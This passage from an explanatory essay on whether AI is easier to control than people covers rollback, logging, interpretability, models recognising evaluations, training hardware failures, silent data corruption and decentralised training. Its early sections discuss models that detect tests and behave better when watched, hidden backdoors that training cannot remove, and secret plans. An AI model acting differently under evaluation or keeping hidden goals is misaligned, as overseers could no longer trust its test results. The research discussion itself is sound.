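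If the model leaks too often, its developer can train it on better answers and run the same 1,000 conversations again. Every copy that loads the new weights gets the fix. The developer can also go back to an earlier version of the model, which an employer can't do with an employee. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and restored the previous version within days. Restoring it didn't undo any advice that people had already followed.

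Developers can also log every message that a model sends or receives through their own software, and have a program search the logs for signs of trouble. A company can read its employees' emails, but it can't record what they say to each other over dinner. The developer's logs wouldn't include messages from a copy of the model running on someone else's machine, though.

### Whether access amounts to understanding

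A person reading one weight per second would need more than 2,200 years to read a model with 70 billion weights, and would understand very little of it. Researchers have made some progress with better tools. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that activity representing Texas appeared inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap showed that they had found a step in the model's reasoning and could change it. But their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out part of what the model had computed.

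Belrose and Pope could reply that developers don't need to understand a model to correct it, because backpropagation finds the necessary changes by itself. This is true of behaviour that developers can observe and score. The hidden backdoors that Ellen cites are harder to correct, because backpropagation can't correct behaviour that never appears during training.

Belrose and Pope also argue that training would tend to remove a secret plan, because the weights that held it could be put to better use on the task. But people can keep a secret wish for years without acting on it, despite everything they learn in the meantime, so a critic might suspect that the argument works only for systems similar to today's language models. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, Belrose replied that she thinks it holds for a wide range of systems, as long as developers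 train them by adjusting their insides directly and don't rely on rewards and punishments, as they would with a person. She adds that even if developers could only write better instructions for a model, they would be better off than with humans, because they could run many controlled experiments.

### Models that recognise a test

The bank's experiment relies on the model behaving the same way with a real caller. A model that detected the test might withhold the balance in all 1,000 conversations and later reveal it to a real caller. Adding more copies wouldn't help, since each would detect the same signs of a test.

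Models can often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each source, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human judges scored 92%. Models have become much more capable since then, so this result is probably a poor guide to the newest ones.

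Developers can use their access to a model to check whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found patterns of activity inside the model that were linked to recognising a test, and suppressed them. With some of these patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that its awareness of being tested had been improving its results. An employer can't run this kind of check on a job applicant. The method works only if researchers find the right patterns, so it is limited by their incomplete understanding of the model.

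A developer can also make tests more realistic by replaying conversations from its logs, with customers' personal details replaced. This is harder for rare and dangerous situations, such as a chance to disable a monitor, because there are few real examples.

### Competition between developers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people could lose control of AI even if controlling it were technically easy. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he gives competition and coordination problems as a main reason for his pessimism. A developer with a month's lead over its rivals might test 100 copies instead of 1,000, or release a model before anyone had read the logs. If 20 developers could each build a dangerous system, people might lose control of one even if 19 of the developers were careful.

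Limits on chips reduce the number of developers who can compete at the highest level, and a licence could require those developers to run tests they might otherwise skip. Officials would still have to know which tests to require. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computing could concentrate power among those who run them, so a government that used chips to restrain AI companies would need limits on how it used that power.

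## Are machine parts really interchangeable?

Ellen's argument and the case for easier control both assume that an operator can swap one chip for another without changing what the AI does. The best evidence comes from large training runs, which use so many chips that one fails every few hours.

### What happens when a chip fails during training

The accelerators in a large training run usually each process some data, exchange results and then begin the next step together. Each may hold only part of the model, so if one fails, the others can't continue. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training.

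*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes how the company behind TikTok recovers from a failure. A monitoring program checks every machine and detects a lost accelerator within 10 seconds. Without these checks, the other machines would wait about ten minutes for a message that would never come. A controller stops the run, removes the faulty machine and activates a spare, which already has the right software and has passed a self-test. The machines then load the last checkpoint and redo the work done since then. For a run on 1,024 machines, ByteDance keeps four spares, which it expects to be enough 99% of the time.

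Suppose the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so on average it erases 15 minutes of work. Every machine in the run has to repeat those 15 minutes, including the ones that didn't fail. With 16,384 accelerators, the loss is 4,096 accelerator-hours, or almost six months of work for one accelerator.

Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save may pause training. If a save takes C seconds, the software saves every T seconds and a failure happens every M seconds on average, then

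share of time lost ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is time spent saving and the second is work repeated after failures. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives T = √(2CM). Wan and colleagues measured a pause of about 13 seconds for a conventional save on more than 16,000 accelerators. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between saves is about nine minutes, and the run loses about 5% of its time. ByteDance's method copies the data in the background and pauses training for 0.02 seconds, so it can save after every step.

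Because the parts are interchangeable, ByteDance sometimes replaces machines and resumes training before it finds out which one is broken. A doctor couldn't replace a patient's organs this way. If a run freezes, the software removes the whole group of machines that seems to be involved, often eight machines of which only one or two are faulty. In one case it replaced six machines with spares, and engineers then spent several days finding the defective chips in two of the machines it had removed.

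### How often parts fail

Meta's training of Llama 3 is the best-known older example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. About 78% of these unexpected interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1% of the interruptions to accelerator faults and another 17.2% to faults in the accelerators' memory.

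The individual parts were quite reliable. The run used 16,384 accelerators and had one unexpected interruption for every 5.8 years of work by a single accelerator. But it needed all of them at once, so a single failure could interrupt the whole run. If one part lasts M years on average, a system that needs N such parts runs for about M/N years before one fails. *MCCL* (2026) applies this to the network links in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. If each link lasts five years on average, the first failure comes in less than half an hour.

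ByteDance's more recent figures cover 778,135 training jobs run over three months, with about 40,000 failures that gave a clear error message and about 6,000 that did not. Most of these jobs were much smaller than Llama 3's training run, but one used 9,600 accelerators for three months. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents for that job, or about one every 12 hours, including 20 restarts to change the code. The job still spent up to 97% of its time on useful training.

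*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from Meta. On about 32,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, Meta had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total.

| Training run | Accelerators | Average time between interruptions | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
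| Three-month job (ByteDance) | 9,600 | about 12 hours | up to 97% |
| Recurring job (Meta) | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta's larger cluster, stopping every machine after a failure | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta's larger cluster, stopping only the affected group | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

At the failure rate Meta saw on 32,000 accelerators, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes. Recovery took 10 of those minutes, leaving 8 for training. The team divided the accelerators into groups that each train a full copy of the model. When an accelerator fails, only its group stops, and the others continue with less data per step. The repaired group copies the current weights from the others and contributes a change of zero in its first round, after which it is synchronized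 with them again. This cuts recovery time from 10 minutes to 3.

This kind of fault tolerance affects control as well as cost. In an ordinary training run, unplugging one accelerator stops all the others until the software restarts them, but with Meta's newer method, most of them keep training. Operators can still stop the whole run through its management software, but if they lost access to that software, they would have to cut the power to much of the site.

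### Chips that give wrong answers

A dead chip is fairly easy to replace because the failure is obvious. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described a worse problem at Google. Some processor cores, the units that carry out a program's instructions, had passed their factory tests but occasionally made calculation errors without warning. The researchers called these cores "mercurial" and found a few in every several thousand machines.

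The checksums that protect files don't catch these errors. If a chip multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, the computer will store and send the 54 perfectly. During training, averaging can spread the mistake. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model should each compute a change of 0.001 to a weight, but a faulty chip makes one copy compute 10,000. The average is about 10, so every copy receives the wrong weight. Something similar happened at Meta, where 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving silent errors or invalid numbers to only seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days.

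Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared 15 faulty servers with 15 healthy ones. They trained identical models on both, using software that fixed the order of every calculation. All the healthy servers produced exactly the same results, which is strong evidence that working parts of the same type are interchangeable. On the faulty servers, the error in a single training step was at most about 5% of the size of the correct adjustment, and usually much less. But the errors built up, and the models' weights gradually moved away from those of the models trained on healthy servers, though they still predicted text about as well. Some models fine-tuned on the faulty servers had sudden jumps in error, and a few of these jumps ruined the weights completely.

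Two models with the same average score may behave differently in rare situations. So a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe has to test its finished weights, even if an earlier run with the same data and settings produced a safe model.

Healthy chips can also become faulty with age. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 accelerators at ByteDance that miscalculated without reporting an error. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared about a year after the chips went into service. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had slowly changed the electrical resistance of their circuits. Standard tests missed more than 60% of the faulty chips, partly because some made mistakes only with particular data. Ellen expects selection to work on small differences between parts, but a chip can't pass its defect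 on to its replacement, and only the errors it has already put into the weights can spread.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty accelerators in 35 million accelerator-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a run on 10,000 accelerators would have an incident about every eight days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Google, of one incident every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. On one faulty chip, a multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰ occasionally gave a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

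Running every calculation twice would catch most such errors, but it would double the cost. Lei and colleagues use a cheaper check for multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training. Take a small example, with the rows of each table separated by a semicolon:

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of the answer add up to 41 and 93. A program can get these totals without the full multiplication by adding up the rows of the second table, which gives 11 and 15, and then calculating 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip had written 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 instead of 41, and the program would detect the error. With large tables, this check takes far less work than the multiplication. Together with other checks, it slowed ByteDance's training by only 0.86%.

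Repairing the damage may also take little computation if the software detects it quickly. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately introduced errors while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Repeating the latest training step after a suspicious change usually limited the harm. The largest models are hundreds of times bigger, so the method still needs testing at full scale.

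### Why healthy machines can disagree

Two healthy machines can run the same model and still give different answers, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The sum includes the 0.1 only if the two large numbers cancel out first. Running a language model involves billions of additions, and their order depends on how the software divides them among a chip's cores.

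A server usually processes several users' requests together, as a batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the variation in answers mainly to changes in the size of this batch. Many engineers had thought the cause was cores finishing in an unpredictable order. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines their totals, which changes the order of the additions. Users can't see how busy the server is, so to them the answers seem to vary at random.

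The lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights. It had set the software to always pick the most likely next word, which removes deliberate randomness, but it still got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". A tiny numerical difference had changed one word, and each later word depended on the ones before it.

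When the lab made the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, using the fixed order took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the lab had done little to speed it up. Exact repetition helps with control because investigators can replay a harmful conversation and see what the model did at each step. But they may need the same type of chip and software version, since a different chip or version can change the order of the additions.

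### Moving a model to another kind of chip

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and wants users to get equally good answers from all three. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company failed to achieve this in August and September 2025.

One fault affected how the program chose the next word on TPUs. Different parts of the program used different levels of precision, so they could identify different words as the most likely. Suppose one part records the highest probability as 0.3004, while another rounds the same value to 0.300. If the program then keeps only words that reach 0.3004, it discards the most likely one. Anthropic had worked around a problem like this in December 2024. When its engineers replaced that workaround with what they thought was a proper solution, they exposed a second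 fault, in a fast method for finding the most likely words. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results on TPUs, but only for certain batch sizes and models, while the same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

A separate mistake in the TPU servers' settings sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault, which was unrelated to differences between chips, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to one model. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made them hard to tell apart. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that other developers saw the episode as a sign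 of how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware.

A model's weights are easy to move between chips, but the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, are not. Engineers write kernels to suit a chip's memory and instructions. Nvidia's CUDA, the most widely used system for writing them, is designed for Nvidia's own chips. Tools such as PyTorch and JAX let developers describe a model once and generate code for several kinds of chip, but the result may be slow until someone rewrites the kernels that do most of the computation. Moving between Nvidia's own chips can also require rewriting, because the fastest kernels for the H100 use instructions that the newer Blackwell chips don't support. A Blackwell accelerator also doesn't fit into an H100 server.

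A thief who copied a model's weights might therefore need weeks of engineering to run the model well on other chips. But this is a weak safeguard, because free software already runs the most common model designs on many kinds of hardware.

### Replacing parts of a person

Kidneys all do the same job, but a patient's immune system treats another person's kidney as foreign. It recognises foreign cells partly by proteins on their surface, known as HLA. Before a kidney transplant, doctors compare the donor's and patient's blood groups and HLA types, and test the patient's blood for antibodies against the donor's cells. Each parent has two sets of HLA genes and passes one to each child, so the chance that two siblings inherit the same sets is ½ × ½, or one in four.

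Identical twins are the closest people come to having standardised parts. The first successful kidney transplant, in Boston in 1954, was between identical twins, and the patient needed no drugs to prevent rejection. Nearly everyone else who receives a kidney has to take such drugs for as long as it works, and the drugs make infections and some cancers more likely. Even with them, a kidney from a dead donor often fails within 10 to 15 years. Since 2024 surgeons have given a few living patients kidneys from gene-edited pigs. If these kidneys lasted, breeders might be able to supply organs to a roughly common specification.

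Artificial parts avoid most of the matching problem. Factories make hip joints in standard sizes, and more than half of them last 25 years. The surgeon still has to fit the joint to the patient's bones, and the patient has to learn to walk on it. A cochlear implant, which sends sound signals directly to the hearing nerve, requires the brain to learn much more. Its electrodes, of which there are about 20, replace thousands of cells in the inner ear. Speech sounds strange or robotic to many people at first, and they need months of practice to understand it well. When a technician replaces an accelerator in a cluster, the other parts don't have to adapt to it.

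Doctors have made some progress in replacing the brain cells that supply dopamine. These cells die in Parkinson's disease, which makes it hard to control movement. In 2025 two research teams reported trials in which surgeons implanted dopamine-producing cells, grown from stem cells, in a total of 19 patients. The new cells survived and made dopamine, and some patients moved better, but the trials were too small to show how well the treatment works. Dopamine cells are relatively easy to replace because new ones can help without reproducing every connection the old ones had.

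Replacing lost tissue is much harder in the cortex, where a person's knowledge depends on which cells connect to which. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University transplanted small pieces of lab-grown human brain tissue into the brains of newborn rats. The tissue formed connections, and some of its cells responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. No one has yet restored lost cortex in a person this way. Even if surgeons could, the new tissue would have none of the old tissue's memories or skills, and there is no saved copy to restore them from.

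Some researchers hope to get around this by replacing the cortex a little at a time, so that the surrounding tissue can take over a function before surgeons remove the part that performed it. Slow-growing brain tumours offer some support for the idea, since patients can sometimes still speak after surgeons remove tissue that language normally depends on, because other areas have gradually taken over its function. But researchers don't know whether a particular memory, such as a friend's face or the way home, would survive this process.

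## How far can one system grow by adding hardware?

The owner of a data centre can keep adding machines, whereas a surgeon who could replace lost cortex would at best return a brain to its old size. The owner can link the machines closely enough to train or run a single larger model, or load the same model onto all of them to run more instances. Ellen's remark that machinery has no natural adult size applies to both uses, but their limits differ. The parts of one model must exchange results many times a second, while two instances may never communicate.

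### What keeps a brain small

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and at birth its brain is less than a third of its adult size. Most of the remaining growth happens in the next few years, before the bones of the skull fuse. Biologists disagree about how much the pelvis limits brain size at birth. Some think birth comes when it does because the mother can't supply a growing fetus with any more energy.

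Energy remains a limit after birth. At about age five, the brain uses more than 40% of the energy a child burns. A brain twice the adult size would need another 400 kilocalories a day, which is easy to get from a supermarket but was much harder for our ancestors to find. It would also need more blood vessels to bring oxygen and carry away heat.

Wiring takes up a larger share of the space in larger mammal brains. Long nerve fibres make up the brain's white matter, and its grey matter contains most of the cell bodies. White matter volume grows roughly as grey matter volume to the power of 1.23, so a brain with twice as much grey matter has about 2.3 times as much white matter.

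Larger brains also have longer delays. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 100 metres per second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to travel the 15 centimetres across a human brain. Most fibres are much slower, and at 10 metres per second the trip takes 15 milliseconds. The speed of an insulated fibre is roughly proportional to its thickness. Suppose a brain doubled in length, width and height without any increase in delay. Each long fibre would have to be twice as long and twice as fast, and therefore twice as thick, so it would take up 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the volume. The brain would also have eight times the volume, so the existing fibres would fill all the new space for wiring, leaving none to connect additional cells.

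A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre.

| Distance | Fastest nerve fibres | Optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm, across a brain | 1.5 milliseconds | 0.75 billionths of a second |
| 5,000 km, across a continent | about 14 hours | 25 milliseconds |

Light in a fibre travels 300 kilometres in the 1.5 milliseconds that a signal needs to cross a brain. A machine the size of a small country could therefore have the same internal delays as a brain, but it would lose more computation while waiting for signals. A nerve cell rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, so it would rarely fire more than once in 1.5 milliseconds. A chip running at 2 billion cycles per second completes 3 million cycles in that time, and 50 million while a signal crosses a continent.

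### Dividing one model among many chips

*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, describes four ways to divide a model's training.

| What engineers divide | What each group of chips does | When the groups exchange results |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the text | Once per training step |
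| Layers | Runs a few of the model's layers and passes the result on | Whenever a result reaches the next group |
| The inside of a layer | Does part of each large multiplication | After every one or two multiplications |
| Experts | Holds some of the model's specialised sub-networks, only a few of which process each word | Twice in every layer that has experts |

Dividing a model by layer leaves chips idle at first, because the last group has nothing to do until the earlier ones have finished. Engineers therefore cut each batch of text into small pieces and feed them in one after another, as on an assembly line. With p groups and m pieces,

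share of time idle = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With eight groups and a single piece, each group is idle seven-eighths of the time. With 56 pieces, this falls to a ninth.

Large training runs combine several methods to split work across chips. The developers of Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, split the data into 64 parts, the layers into 8 groups and each layer into 8 parts, which used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

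The way engineers divide a model also determines how far apart its chips can be. Suppose a trained model has 120 layers, and the chips that share each layer exchange results twice per layer, with a delay of 9 microseconds each time. The 240 exchanges add about 2.2 milliseconds per token, so the model can't write more than about 460 tokens per second. If the two halves of every layer were 5,000 kilometres apart, the delays would add up to six seconds per token. But if the first 60 layers were in one city and the last 60 were in another city 5,000 kilometres away, each token would need only one round trip, which takes 50 milliseconds. The model could then write up to 20 tokens per second, which is still faster than people talk.

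When groups of chips train copies of a model on different data, they must all end each step with the same average of their weight changes. If each of N machines sent its full list of changes to all the others, it would have to send the list N − 1 times. A ring all-reduce needs much less traffic. The machines form a ring and cut their lists into N pieces. In each round, every machine passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 rounds, each machine holds the complete total for one piece, and in another N − 1 rounds the machines pass these totals around the ring. Each machine therefore sends

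2(N − 1)/N × size of the list

Each machine sends 1.5 times the size of the list of changes when there are four machines and 1.998 times when there are a thousand. The amount never reaches double, however many machines are added. If the model has 140 gigabytes of changes, each of the thousand machines sends about 280 gigabytes, which takes 5.6 seconds at 400 gigabits per second.

But the number of rounds grows with the number of machines, and each round adds a delay. A thousand machines need 1,998 rounds, which add a total delay of about 0.02 seconds at 10 microseconds per round, or 50 seconds at 25 milliseconds. Engineers can also send the results along a branching tree, where the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines.

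Some of the work in any job can't be divided at all. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the effect. If a share p of the work can be divided among N machines and the rest can't, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

When 95% of a job can be divided among machines, 20 machines do it about 10 times as fast as one, 100 machines 17 times, and 1,000 machines 19.6 times. No number of machines can make it 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% alone takes a twentieth of the original time. These figures come from Amdahl's law, which assumes that the job stays the same size. But developers with more chips usually train a larger model on more text instead of finishing the old job sooner, and this adds mostly work that can be divided.

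### How close training runs are to the limits

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how large a training run could become if it had to finish within three months. Beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, chips would spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, and adding chips would become increasingly wasteful. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ operations, delays alone would make it impossible to finish the run in three months. Epoch AI calls this second limit the latency wall.

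The latency wall follows from a short calculation. By a common rule, a model with W weights should train on about 20W tokens. If each step uses a batch of B tokens, training takes 20W/B steps, which must happen one after another. Each step involves at least four exchanges per layer, two on the way forward and two on the way back. For L layers and a delay of d per exchange, this means

training time ≥ 80 × W × L × d ÷ B

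With 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training, the number of weights, W, can be at most about 400 trillion. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training on 20W tokens takes 6 × W × 20W, or about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

This formula does not include the number of chips, so buying more of them doesn't help. Shorter delays would help, but delays have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important property of the hardware. Epoch AI thinks larger batches are the most promising way around this limit. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to change each weight, but beyond some size the extra text adds very little. A study that came out a few days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's found that the useful size grows faster with the amount of training data than their paper assumed. If it is right, chips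 would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, 150 times the original estimate. The estimate is a poor basis for predicting when growth will stop, because one assumption can change it this much.

The largest data centres are still below even the lower figure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, follows with about 946. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About a fifth of Epoch AI's power estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the two sites could easily be the reverse. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, equivalent to about 1.11 million H100s, according to Epoch AI data reported by the Russian site iXBT in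 *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026).

If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 90 days at 40% of its top speed, it would perform

1.11 × 10⁶ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations

This is about a sixth of 2 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site could reach the lower limit in about a year and a half. However, a site's capacity is only an upper bound on the size of any one computation there, because a data centre often runs many jobs at once and Epoch AI counts buildings usually less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre even if no network connects them.

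Limits on electricity may force developers to split a training run across several sites before limits on data movement do. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a run could draw 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though the institute expects developers to build larger single sites first. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a network of American sites could support runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations if the connections between them were fast enough.

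### Training with fewer messages

Most long-distance connections are too slow for machines to combine their changes after every step. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), computers do this over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 million bits per second. Training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years.

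Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a way around this in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), lets each site work alone for many steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
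4. The sites average these movements.
5. A program uses the average, together with the direction of earlier rounds, to set new weights.
6. Every site loads the new weights and starts the next round.

Suppose a weight starts the round at 1.0, and training moves it to 1.3 at one site and 1.1 at another. The average change is +0.2. If the previous round changed the weight by +0.1 and the program also adds half of that, the new weight is 1.25. Carrying over part of the earlier change helps because changes that reflect patterns in the data tend to recur from round to round, while accidental ones tend to cancel out.

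With 500 steps per round, the sites send 500 times less data. Averaging works because the copies return to the same weights before they drift far apart. But after the first step of a round, each site calculates changes for weights that no other site has, so the result differs from what a single model would have learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this problem as a tradeoff between reducing communication and combining the changes well.

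In the original method, the sites also stop training to send all their changes at once. The sites training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, worked for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments, sends them at different times while training continues, and rounds each change to a 4-bit number. It needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. Other methods send only the largest changes and save the rest until they are large enough to send.

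Even then, every site had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own speed and sends fragments of its model weights to a central program. The program needs fragments from only a minimum number of groups, which can be one. If there is spare time, it waits briefly for others. It then combines what it has, giving more influence to groups that have processed more text. A group that has been offline for a long time copies up-to-date weights from another group and resumes training.

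The researchers tested this by training a model with 5 billion weights while simulating failures among 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. With eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional method that continues without the failed chips. The two models averaged 69.8 and 69.7 on language tests, and a conventional model trained without failures averaged 70.1.

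In another experiment, the eight groups used two generations of chips and ran at different speeds. When the central program waited for all eight, they did useful work only 84% of the time. When it accepted work from the first group to finish, without waiting for the others, no group was ever idle, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any group idle. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that the system reached one training result more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further by letting the copies differ slightly at all times, as long as regular mixing keeps the differences small.

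The quality these methods lose depends on the number of sites and how often they communicate. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared small language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With two machines, ordinary training reached 34.1, while DiLoCo reached 35.4 when the machines communicated every 128 steps and 36.4 when they communicated every 512. With four machines, though, DiLoCo communicating every 128 steps did slightly better than ordinary training, so differences this small may partly reflect chance or the choice of settings.

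According to Epoch AI, splitting a training run across eight sites instead of one lowers the model's quality as much as cutting the computing used for training by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a run at one site. Nobody has tested this at close to that size. Douillard and colleagues found that training split across eight groups matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights, but they compared scores on standard tests, which may hardly change when training uses 1.5 times less computing.

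Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, is one of the largest models fully trained over the ordinary internet. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants, each with eight B200 chips, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with the right hardware could join or leave during training. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the model as broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in one place, and Clark says people would have been happy to use it in 2023 or 2024. Every participant had to hold a full copy of the model, and Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* points out that suitable hardware cost each of them about $50 an hour. Macrocosmos, which is promoting its own method, says it has now trained a model with roughly 100 billion weights.

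DiLoCoX, a variant that also divides the model itself, trained a model with 107 billion weights over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, reported it as the largest of its kind. But 0G, the company behind it, says this was a proof of concept with only 4,000 training steps and a simulated slow network. Training ran 357 times faster than ordinary training would have on the same connection, but the model's error was 7.7% higher.

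Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations (6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens). Colossus 2, running at 40% of its top speed, could do that in about 18 minutes. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used a thousandth of the computing of the leading models, but that their computing was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leaders. It doubts that internet runs will catch up this decade, because they would have to find enough chips. Folding@home, the volunteer project from which Sotala took his figures, could at its peak have trained a model about as large as GPT-4 in 100 days. For a company that owns several gigawatt sites, the methods used to train over the internet already remove much of the need to put all its hardware in one place.

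### Why more instances are not one larger mind

Adding chips alone doesn't make a finished model more capable. The chips can make it answer faster or serve more people, but its weights stay the same, and a larger model needs new training. Running more instances of a model is much easier than training a larger one. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents had been doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August.

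Each of these agents works from its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far, so together they don't form a single mind 30,000 times as large. Suppose ten instances each read one chapter of a contract. The first chapter defines "delivery" in an unusual way, and the ninth sets a penalty for late delivery. An instance that had read both chapters could notice that the definition affects the penalty. With ten readers, the first has to send the definition to the ninth, which is hard if the first doesn't know that the definition matters.

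Far more information passes between the parts of a model than between instances that exchange text. A large model might pass 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each from one layer to the next for every token, or about 131,000 bits. If it sends another instance a single token from a vocabulary of about 131,000, that token carries at most 17 bits. The receiving instance gets the token, but not the probabilities the first instance assigned to it and to the alternatives.

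More instances do help when a problem needs many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each instance has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, 1,000 instances have a 63% chance of finding at least one right answer. If the problem is beyond the model, each instance's chance is zero, and even a million instances will all fail. The attempts are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because instances with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

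### How organisations of people and agents grow

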